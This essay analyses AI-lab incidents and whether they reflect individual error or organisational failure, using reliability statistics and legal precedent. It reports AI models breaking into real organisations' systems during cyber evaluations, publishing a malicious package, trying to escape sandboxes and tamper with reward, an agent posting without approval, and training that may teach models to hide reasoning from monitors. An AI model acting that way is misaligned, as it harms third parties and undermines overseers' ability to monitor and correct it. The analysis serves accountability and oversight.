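Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users who read its system prompt, which xAI left open for review, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change after users pointed it out.

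At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's system prompt again. Grok began making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and users again noticed. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented its code review. xAI restored the old prompt and began publishing its system prompts on GitHub. According to The Decoder, the company also promised stricter review and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

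The February change resembles the well-meant violations that HSE describes. Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help, and a new employee who has not absorbed the company's culture may not know that approval is necessary. If xAI relied on culture to make employees seek approval, it had no real barrier against unapproved changes. An American tribunal would ask whether the company had a rule and had told the employee about it, and Babuschkin's remark about culture does not establish either.

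The May change looks more like a deliberate breach, since xAI had a review process and somebody bypassed it. But the company had learned three months earlier that one employee could alter a public chatbot's instructions, so it can hardly call the May breach unforeseeable. Its promise of round-the-clock monitoring also suggests that nobody was watching when the change was made at 3:15 a.m.

xAI did not name the person or explain how they avoided the review, and a company embarrassed by its chatbot's politics has an obvious reason to blame an unnamed employee. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether an employee acted alone or someone senior approved the change. A regulator deciding the case should ask for the log of the change before hearing arguments about the company's system.

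### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Developers try to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning, often called the chain of thought, away from the code that scores the model in training, so that monitors can still rely on that reasoning. In an April 2026 risk update on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes came from office tasks, tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

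*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic's failure was organisational. Redwood points out that a separate error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in a much smaller number of episodes. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood thinks Anthropic should have reworked its process when it noticed the earlier error.

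Redwood estimates that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger problem. If 8% of episodes were exposed, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about once in 4,000 tries. The earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would have missed it about 99% of the time. Redwood thinks it should have taken a few hours to notice the larger error and a couple of weeks to build a process that would catch most such faults before training, which is little work for a company training some of the world's most capable models.

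Redwood suggests that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking all of them, but concedes that this is speculation. It also concedes that Anthropic did not rely much on the model's reasoning in its safety case at the time. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because due care depends on what a check protects. It would count for less for a developer that told regulators it could detect a dangerous model by reading its thoughts.

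Anthropic's later report, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), largely supports Redwood. It traces the exposure to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the company's training environments (the tasks a model practises on, together with their scoring code), and other faults to messy code that had built up over time. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the software and required every fixed environment to pass a new certification before anyone could train on it. During the freeze staff flagged over 10% of the environments for some problem, though not all of these problems involved reasoning. One person's slip could explain a single wrong setting but not faults on that scale.

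The same account describes a more straightforward human error. Anthropic used automated monitors to flag training environments where a model could cheat, and human reviewers decided what to do about each flag. The reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in training. The employee at Lingen who replaced the radioactive labels on an "empty" container made the same type of error. Anthropic says it was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them, so the reviewers were probably under pressure. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

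The harm such a dismissal can do is hard to measure, but Anthropic tried by training a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack simulated companies and tamper with its own reward. None of the other models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. The experiment exaggerates the effect of a few missed flags because it deliberately concentrated the bad environments. It does show that the reviewers' work mattered for safety as well as for the quality of the training data.

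Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning hidden from graders during training. OpenAI then built a system to detect such exposure, scanned its earlier training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage, because the graders' scores hardly changed when they could see the reasoning, and a measure of how easily people could monitor the model stayed fairly constant.

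Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare events. If a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen in only about 15 of every million episodes overall. That is too few to change the average score, yet the model might learn to stop mentioning it. Redwood roughly estimated a 3% chance that training had suppressed something of this sort.

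If a training error teaches a model to leave things out of its reasoning, the harm is unusually hard to judge because the error has damaged the evidence investigators would use. When a monitor stops, by contrast, investigators can look at what the model did while the monitor was off. Neither company can show that it lost nothing. The public record also does not establish whether one engineer or several teams connected the wrong input at OpenAI, so it does not allow a verdict. OpenAI deserves credit for the automatic scan, which found an error nobody had been looking for in those runs.

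### A test environment with an open internet connection

The most harmful of the seven cases is also the one a company has most directly blamed on human error. Developers measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran some of these in environments built by Irregular, an Israeli security firm. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

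Some models that could not reach a simulated target searched the internet instead and broke into real organisations' systems. One reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour.

Anthropic named the checks that could have prevented this. Someone could have validated every route to the internet before the exercises began, perhaps just by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. Real-time monitoring and a closer reading of the transcripts would also have helped. The company said in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, which a patent board would recognise as a fault.

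Nobody noticed the incidents in Anthropic's test runs for about six months. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. The search missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January, as Anthropic reported in September. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

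Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers chose a fictional company name for one exercise, and that "due to human oversight" the name matched a real domain. The firm normally checks such names, but this domain was not widely known. That is a poor reason for missing it, because a lookup finds an obscure domain as easily as a famous one. Internet standards also reserve endings such as ".test", which can never belong to a real company, though using one would make the exercise less realistic. Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run, since somebody could register a matching domain after the first check.

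The two companies' accounts do not quite agree. Irregular says the issue originated in a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says that each of the three incidents it first reported involved a different scenario. The difference matters to any claim that the mistake was isolated. One wrong setting in one exercise could be a slip. But if several exercises were wrongly online, either they shared a faulty component or somebody repeated the error, and in both cases the companies would have had more chances to notice it.

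Irregular also points out that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first review is consistent with that, with incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. These figures measure how often models took advantage of an open connection. The connection must have been wrongly open more often than that, but neither company has published that rate. The rarity of incidents is a good excuse for being slow to find the break-ins, but it does not excuse the connection being open.

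In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said a misunderstanding had left the isolation guards set up incorrectly, and that the fix was "very straightforward" and took less than a day. Both remarks hurt the firm more than they help. Irregular usually had to finish its evaluations in 48 to 72 hours, and an employer that accepts such deadlines is responsible for the pressure they create. Under Learned Hand's formula, a precaution that takes less than a day also has a very low burden.

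Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. They probably missed the same fault because each trusted Irregular to isolate the models and did not test the isolation itself. A developer could argue that a fault missed by four rich companies must have been hard to see, but that explanation is less likely. Motorola's coordinator made a similar assumption about an outside firm and the board forgave her, but only late renewal fees were at issue.

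The configuration error only partly explains what the models did. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the models behave as intended. In September it withdrew much of that judgement, after further analysis suggested that the models had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. A developer that blames one wrong setting should therefore expect others to respond that it relied on a single safeguard to contain a reckless model.

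Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations and made several changes before resuming them. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, a new classifier blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now verify the isolation before every evaluation, and should run monitoring that stops a model if it goes outside the exercise's scope. The case is best described as an organisational failure at both companies, whoever made the original error. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident with an Anthropic model in August, but its testers had deliberately given that model internet access, so the incident involved no such setup error.

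### An engineer who followed an AI agent's advice

At Meta in 2026, a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

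Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or doing other checks. That may be true, but it is an odd defence, because the agent had posted without permission and one employee was apparently able to expose the data without anybody else approving the change. The public account omits who discovered the exposure and what Meta changed afterwards, so it isn't enough to determine whether the cause was one person's mistake or a failure of access control.

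Futurism reports that Amazon's in-house AI coding tool made faulty changes that caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services in 2025. In one case, the tool deleted an entire coding environment. Amazon later promised more human oversight of AI-assisted changes.

### How the cases sort

| Case | Time before discovery | Who found it | Known harm | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reversed reward, 2019 | One overnight run | The researchers, after the run | None outside the lab | One slip, with nobody watching |
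| Claude Opus 4's missing dataset, 2025 | Not public; found before release | Anthropic's staff | None outside the lab | Probably one lapse |
| Grok's prompt, February and May 2025 | Apparently short | Users | Biased and false answers to the public | Deliberate changes and weak controls; no firm verdict on May |
| Reasoning exposed to graders, Anthropic | Through the training of several models | Anthropic | Less trustworthy reasoning | Organisational failure |
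| Reasoning exposed to graders, OpenAI | Through the training of several models | An automated scan | The same, probably small | No verdict possible |
| Claude Code's source map, 2026 | Probably hours | An outside researcher | Exposure of company code | A repeated slip; probably organisational |
| Irregular's open connection, 2026 | About six months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Break-ins at real organisations | Organisational failure at both firms |
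| Meta's data exposure, 2026 | Almost two hours | Not public | Unauthorised access inside the company | No verdict possible |

### Why the known cases are a selected sample

These cases are not a measure of how often mistakes happen. Some became public because anyone could read Grok's answers or download Claude Code. The faults in training became public because the developers chose to report them, though California's SB 53 would probably not have required them to.

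Anthropic appears in more of these cases than any other company, partly because it publishes so much. Redwood thanked the company for its openness while criticising its processes, and a regulator that treated every disclosure as proof of carelessness would soon receive fewer disclosures. By contrast, when Google's Gemini model reached the systems of three companies during tests in May 2026, Google confirmed this publicly only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*. Google had notified the three companies and the federal authorities, and said the model had stopped in each case.

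OpenAI has admitted that its disclosures of misaligned behaviour were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and that it often waited until it could combine several incidents in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It published six new incidents together with a framework for faster reporting, and warned that these incidents do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. Under the framework, any employee can flag a problem and ask the company to publish it, but technical staff decide whether to publish it.

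Published cases also leave out most of the errors that a second check caught in time. A court needs to know about those errors to judge whether a developer's checks work reliably or the developer was just lucky. The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training is a rare published example. A developer that claims its checks normally work will have to produce evidence of other caught errors from its own logs.

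## Judging whether a system of checks was satisfactory

Whether a system normally works depends on how often staff make errors and how many of those errors the checks catch. Companies rarely have these figures ready after an accident. The company in the hospital scenario can say only that its monitor ran for a year without trouble.

### The records to ask for

A regulator or court can ask for six kinds of evidence, each as it stood on the day before the accident.

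| Ask for | What it can establish | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The written procedure for the check | What the company intended, and who was responsible | Staff worked from memory, or the company revised the text after the accident |
| Logs of each time the check ran | That the check happened in practice | Approvals that took seconds; several steps ticked off at once |
| Errors the check caught, and errors it missed | How often the check works | No caught errors at all |
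| Near misses | Which failures recur, and what stopped them | Luck stopped them, or staff had no reason to report them |
| Tests with deliberately planted errors | How the check performs when it is needed | Staff knew about the test, or the errors were easy to spot |
| Rosters and workload | Whether the reviewers had time to do the job | The roster lists people who were covering two jobs |

The written procedure is the weakest evidence, because staff may not follow it. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes an assembly plant where an inspector had to look up the correct torque for a part, watch the assembler tighten it and confirm the reading on the wrench's meter. In practice, the assembler called over a friend, told him the correct figure and tightened the part while looking at the friend instead of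 the meter. Eventually the friend said it was fine.

By the handbook's estimate, that inspection would have caught about 90% of wrong settings if done properly. Done this way, it caught none, so anyone who relied on the paperwork would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten. An AI developer's approval log could mislead a court in the same way, since a click on "approve" looks identical whether or not the reviewer read the change. The time between request and approval helps somewhat, because a reviewer who approves a 300-line change in eight seconds has not read it.

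Discipline may not fix the problem either. At another plant, managers threatened technicians with severe penalties, such as loss of pay, for not using the step-by-step procedures. The technicians still barely glanced at the procedures, and matters improved only when somebody rewrote them with fewer words. A record of simplifying a rule that nobody followed may therefore be better evidence of care than a record of reprimands.

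A court should look especially closely at how staff restore equipment after maintenance. In their checklist for procedures, Swain and Guttmann report that up to three-quarters of undetected errors in setting valves and switches occurred during restoration, because an independent check was less likely then. They wanted the person checking to look at the equipment itself and not just at log entries and tags. After an engineer has paused a monitor, the equivalent is for a second person to confirm that data is arriving again.

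A company that reports catching no errors needs to explain why. The handbook's general error rate for a simple slip or omission is 3 in 1,000. At that rate, engineers making 20,000 settings changes would get about 60 wrong. If reviewers caught none, they were probably missing them, although software that rejects bad values before review could also explain the result.

Staffing records matter because people stop checking properly when they are short of time. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) cites focus groups in which intensive care nurses said that the layout of the ward made it hard to find a second checker, and that routine checks bred complacency. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) reports similar problems at a British nuclear company, where two-person checks had become superficial, some staff assumed somebody else would spot any errors, and people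 hesitated to challenge a superior's work. A developer's night shift may well have one senior engineer making changes and one junior engineer approving them, which is a bad arrangement even if both are competent.

### What a clean record is worth

Companies usually offer a clean record first, and statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could be despite that record. If each operation has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance of *n* operations in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no complications, for samples of more than 30.

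With 350 clean operations, about the length of the shipping record at ANF Lingen, the limit is 3/350, so the true failure rate could be as high as one in 117. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, a company would need 30,000 clean operations. A large developer may have that many settings changes on record, but it will not have that many training runs of its most capable models.

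The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If staff would have noticed only one in four, the 350 operations provide about as much evidence as 88, and the limit rises to 3.4%. In the hospital scenario, nobody at the company noticed for nine days that a monitor had stopped working, so an earlier two-hour gap could easily have gone unnoticed too.

It also assumes that each operation tested the check. The monitor is tested only when a model acts dangerously or someone simulates an incident, so its year without alarms does not amount to 365 successful tests. The London attorney's good record was weak evidence about his backup diary for the same reason.

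Low-risk work causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer has completed 10,000 runs of small models and 20 runs of models that can hack into other systems, all without incident. Pooling the runs gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, but the 20 dangerous runs alone give about 14%, using the exact formula because the sample is too small for the rule of three. The pooled figure is nearly useless for judging the next dangerous run, because a capable model may try to get around the monitor, which a small one cannot do. A court should ask for the record of the runs that resembled the one that failed.

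By the time anyone argues about the record, it includes at least one failure. With one failure in 350 operations, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.9% to about 1.4%.

The rule can also be unfair to a developer, because a regulator who treats its upper limit as the actual failure rate will usually overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overstatement grows when someone combines several such limits. If a release process has ten steps and all ten went well 350 times, adding up ten limits of 0.9% suggests that about 9% of releases could fail. But the whole process also went well 350 times, so its limit is still 0.9%.

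When the record is short, judging the system requires other knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they know about the risk and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Two standard ways of representing ignorance give different average failure rates for the 20 dangerous runs, 4.5% and 2.4%. A regulator would do better to ask how often similar monitoring software fails at other companies and what happened the last time this developer rebuilt its own.

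### What a second reviewer adds

Developers often answer doubts about one reviewer by pointing out that they have two. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% only if the second is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. Swain and Guttmann call such independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

The THERP method divides dependence into five levels. Its formulas take *k*, the share of errors that the second reviewer would miss working alone, and give the share that the second reviewer misses among errors the first has already missed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the same formulas from the final 1983 edition.

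In this illustrative example, engineers make 5,000 settings changes a year, and 1% of them, or 50, contain an error that affects safety. One reviewer misses 10% of these errors, so five a year get through. The last column gives the number that would also get past a second reviewer with the same miss rate.

| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer's miss rate | Errors a year that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
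| Zero | *k* | 10% | 0.5 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 14.5% | 0.7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 23% | 1.1 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 55% | 2.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5 |

Each formula is a weighted average of *k* and 1, and the weight on 1 increases with dependence. Under high dependence, the second reviewer prevents about two errors a year, half as many as the company would expect from simple multiplication.

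The 1% error rate is invented, but the 10% miss rate is the handbook's estimate for routine checking with a written checklist. The handbook estimates 20% for routine checking without written material, 5% for an unusual one-off check, and 1% for a check that involves taking a measurement. For routine work it assumes high dependence between successive checkers and counts no benefit from a third. On those assumptions, a developer that requires four approvals for every change gets little more protection against errors than it would from two.

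The handbook bases the level of dependence on how close together two tasks are in time and place, and how similar the people are in training, status and responsibility. When in doubt, an analyst should choose the higher level. Two engineers from the same team are highly dependent if they approve a change within the same minute after reading the same note from its author ("just a rename, tests pass"). Dependence is probably much lower if the second reviewer works out the correct setting from the plan for the run before seeing what the engineer typed. The patent boards ask whether a cross-check involves a second person or an automated alert, but under THERP even a second person may add very little.

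The formulas look more exact than they are. Yang and Park report that the original weights (5%, about 14% and 50%) had no documented basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. They estimated the weights from errors by students operating a simulated nuclear plant, and across eight pairs of tasks the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, with only one or two in which a student failed both tasks. The same student also did both tasks, so the results are weak evidence about reviewers who check someone else's work. An expert witness who tells a court that 1.14 errors a year will get past the checks is claiming too much, but assuming zero dependence is probably a larger mistake.

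An older experiment described in the handbook gives a rough check. Experienced inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of defects in a first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. A second inspection as good as the first, and independent of it, would have found about 25% more. In THERP's terms, this shortfall implies a weight of around 39%, between moderate and high dependence. Some of the shortfall may have come from the remaining defects being harder to see, but the effect is the same for a developer, since errors that get past the first reviewer also tend to be hard to spot.

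Watson and Sides add that a second check can do harm, because people may work less carefully when they expect somebody else to catch their errors, and that one person alone sometimes does better than two. Swain and Guttmann considered this a misconception and knew of no such case in the work they studied. Their view is convincing when the reviewer is good. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors, engineers would have to make more than ten times as many before the company was worse off. But if the reviewer catches only 30%, an increase of about 43% in errors would cancel the benefit, so a weak review that everybody trusts may be worse than none.

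### Measured rates of checking

Hospitals have studied double checks more than most workplaces, with disappointing results. According to Human Reliability, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) found that nurses carried out more than 90% of the double checks that hospital rules required when giving medicines, but only 1% of administrations had a truly independent check. Observers in the study watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. Mandatory double checks had no significant association with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked by choice, perhaps because they chose the cases that worried them.

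ISMP's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from an American medication safety organisation, is more positive and cites studies in which independent double checks detected up to 95% of errors. The two findings are compatible because a check can work very well when two people do it separately, but most hospital checks are not done that way. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) suggests that checks may never be truly independent in real workplaces, since any hint about the expected answer can lead the second person to see it. So a developer that cites a 95% detection rate should have to prove that its own reviewers work separately.

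In the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) rode with airline crews on 60 flights and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, about 15 per flight. Many were lapses in using checklists or in monitoring, which are meant to catch other errors. All 60 flights were normal operations, so an airline could truthfully have described its system as working well on each one.

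ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Few of those screeners would have had a bad record, because a screener who misses a weapon normally doesn't find out.

Software review is the closest comparison for an AI developer. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. In an online experiment by Braz and colleagues (2021), *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 146 participants reviewed code with a common and easily fixed flaw. Sixty still could not find it after the researchers warned them it was there. Both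 studies used outsiders reading unfamiliar code, so an AI developer's own engineers should do better, but the handbook's 10% miss rate looks optimistic for subtle errors. Swain and Guttmann themselves reported that industrial inspectors caught between 30% and 90% of defects.

People are worst at detecting errors when errors are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) describes a laboratory imitation of baggage screening in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As a developer's engineers get better at avoiding errors, its reviewers expect to find fewer. If the log shows fewer caught errors, a regulator therefore cannot tell from the log alone whether the engineers have improved or the reviewers have stopped looking.

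People also find it hard to check the output of AI systems. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%. A developer that has an engineer approve an AI system's work should assume that the engineer will often agree with it when it is wrong, unless the developer has measured otherwise.

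Evidence on AI systems as reviewers is more mixed, and it goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reported that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than contractors paid to review it. The models also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, although they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone, with fewer false reports.

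The benchmark *SPOT* (Son et al., 2025) tested models on 83 scientific papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported were real. Models have improved greatly, so these figures probably understate what an AI reviewer could do now. A developer should test its AI reviewer on errors its own staff make, and test again whenever it changes the model.

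Planting errors is the best way to get such figures. Airport software already inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. An AI developer could add false settings changes, blocked from taking effect, to its reviewers' queue, or cut the data to a test monitor and time how long it takes anyone to respond. The hospital scenario would have gone differently if the company had run the second test even once.

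The rule of three applies here too. If reviewers catch all of 20 planted errors, they could still be missing up to 14% of errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones and appear at realistic intervals, because staff who know they are being tested will be unusually alert. Testers can only plant kinds of error that someone has thought of, so a good result is strong evidence that reviewers catch those kinds but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones.

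### Hindsight after an accident

Everyone who judges the system after an accident knows the outcome, and that knowledge affects their judgement. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. One group judged this in advance, as if at an administrative hearing, and another judged parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood.

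Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* describes an experiment using a case resembling a real accident on the Buffalo River. Participants judged whether a city should have somebody tend a drawbridge as a precaution against a flood. Only 24% of those judging in advance thought the precaution justified. Of those judging after the flood, a majority found the city negligent for omitting it, and this group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. A third group judged in hindsight after receiving instructions designed to reduce the effect of hindsight, but the instructions made no significant difference.

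*Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which knowing the outcome biased professional judges too, when they assessed a criminal negligence case. Earlier evidence about judges was sparse and inconsistent, and one experiment on one case does not establish how large the effect is in real courts.

*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes an accident seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which makes people assume that whoever caused it was careless. A developer can counter hindsight bias with risk estimates it wrote before the accident. Outcome bias is harder to counter, because a juror might accept that the risk was one in 100,000 and still feel that a company whose model injured patients must have done something wrong.

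*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) argues that a bad outcome can be real evidence of a bad decision, and proposes a framework for how much weight it deserves. Suppose a regulator thinks that one developer in five is careless, that careless developers have a serious accident once every 50 years, and that careful ones have one every 1,000 years. After an accident, the chance that this developer is careless rises from 20% to about 83%. If careless developers have accidents only twice as often as careful ones, it rises to just 33%. An accident is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness when care greatly reduces the risk, but nobody has the data to say how much care reduces it in AI development.

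Wittlin's point applies less strongly once a court has examined the logs, the staffing and the results of planted errors, because the accident mostly bears on the same facts. A court that gives the accident full weight on top of those records counts some of the evidence twice.

Warnings are especially easy to misjudge in hindsight. Suppose the company's records contain a message from the third day of the silence saying that the monitor seemed quiet. After the accident, it looks like a clear alarm. Judging it fairly requires knowing how many similar messages staff had sent in the previous year and how many of them pointed to a real problem. If there were 40 and all were harmless, ignoring the next one was an understandable mistake, though it may still have been careless if checking would have taken two minutes.

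A regulator can reduce hindsight bias by giving outside engineers a description of the company's checks as they stood before the accident, mixed with descriptions from other developers, and asking them to rate each one without knowing which developer had the accident. This works better for disputes about judgement, such as whether to repeat an expensive evaluation, than for cases where a simple safeguard was missing. Hindsight hardly affects the verdict on the silent monitor, because an alert for missing data would have taken so little work to add.

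## Mistakes by managers, staff and AI agents

A good system of checks may excuse an engineer's slip but not the same slip by the head of safety. Patent boards forgive assistants' mistakes much more readily than attorneys', and English criminal courts long treated a shop manager's failures differently from a director's. AI developers employ everyone from night-shift engineers to executives who set release dates. They also give work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The older rules were not written with such agents in mind.

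### The attorney's own slip

In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1095/06* (2008), a patent attorney acting for the University of Greenwich had until 20 July 2005 to file an appeal. He drafted the notice, got the university's go-ahead on 11 July and then somehow came to believe he had filed it. He discovered the mistake when he checked his file in September. He guessed that he had told his secretary the matter was in hand and that she had therefore thrown away the reminder. By his count he had met more than 8,000 deadlines, and he had never asked for re-establishment before.

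The board refused his request. The firm's reminders had worked, but its system had no safeguard against the attorney failing to act on them. The board said that a representative "must be presumed to be supervising his own work continuously", so he cannot excuse his own failure to act as an isolated mistake unless special circumstances explain it. It also declined to consider his personal record, although boards give firms credit for years of trouble-free operation.

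*T 592/11* (2012), in K's Law's English translation from the German, gives a historical reason for the rule. A paralegal and a qualified representative in a company's patent department both miscalculated the same deadline, and the company filed two days late. The board looked at the records of the 1973 conference that adopted the European Patent Convention. The delegates had discussed excusing an employee's negligence, but the reports mentioned no discussion of excusing negligence by the applicant or its representative. The board concluded that negligence by either of them could not be excused. According to xepc.eu's *CLR III E 5.5.4.E Ultimate responsibility of the representative*, the Enlarged Board reached the same result from the same history in R 18/13.

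The delegates' silence is weak evidence, since they may not have considered the point. Continuous self-supervision is also unrealistic, because qualified people still make slips. The board in T 1095/06 itself accepted that an attorney with hundreds of deadlines a year will occasionally miss one.

The better justification is that the attorney runs the office and can arrange for somebody else to catch his lapses. On that view, an attorney who made such an arrangement deserves some credit if it unexpectedly fails too. The board in T 1095/06 left this possibility open, but the board in T 592/11 rejected it. It reasoned that an attorney must still verify the deadline when the file reaches him even if two assistants have checked it, so he should not be treated more leniently for doing the second check himself.

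The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0198/16* (2018) shows how an attorney who checks an assistant's work can be worse off than one who does not. On Christmas Eve 2015, the only formalities officer in a Dutch firm's Eindhoven office filed an appeal for Samsung without the payment form. The attorney had agreed to check the filing because she was busy that day. He looked at the receipt on 28 December, with a week left to pay, but did not notice that the form was missing. Samsung's lawyers complained of a perverse incentive, because an attorney who never looked at the receipt could blame the officer, whose isolated mistake might be excusable. The board replied that he had promised to check, so he had to do it thoroughly, and that a representative's mistake is not excusable "whether isolated or not".

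That reply is enough to decide this case, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the next attorney may not promise to check. Just Patent Law (2018) adds that the Enlarged Board's decision, on which the board relied, concerned only the monitoring of deadlines. Samsung also lost for a stronger reason, which was that the attorney had never expressly told the officer to pay the fee.

A regulator who copied the strict rule would give AI developers a reason to keep senior safety staff out of routine reviews. The approach in T 1095/06 is better for AI developers because it rewards them for building checks that can catch senior staff's errors.

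### Companies and the people who act for them

English criminal law drew the line between staff and company much higher up, above the level of a shop manager. In September 1969 a Tesco supermarket in Northwich advertised Radiant washing powder at 2s 11d, a shilling below the normal price. When the reduced packs sold out, an assistant refilled the shelf with full-price ones and did not tell the manager, Mr Clement. A pensioner was charged 3s 11d and complained. According to the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), Clement had written "All special offers O.K." in the shop's record book that morning without checking the shelf. He filled in that week's earlier entries only after the complaint.

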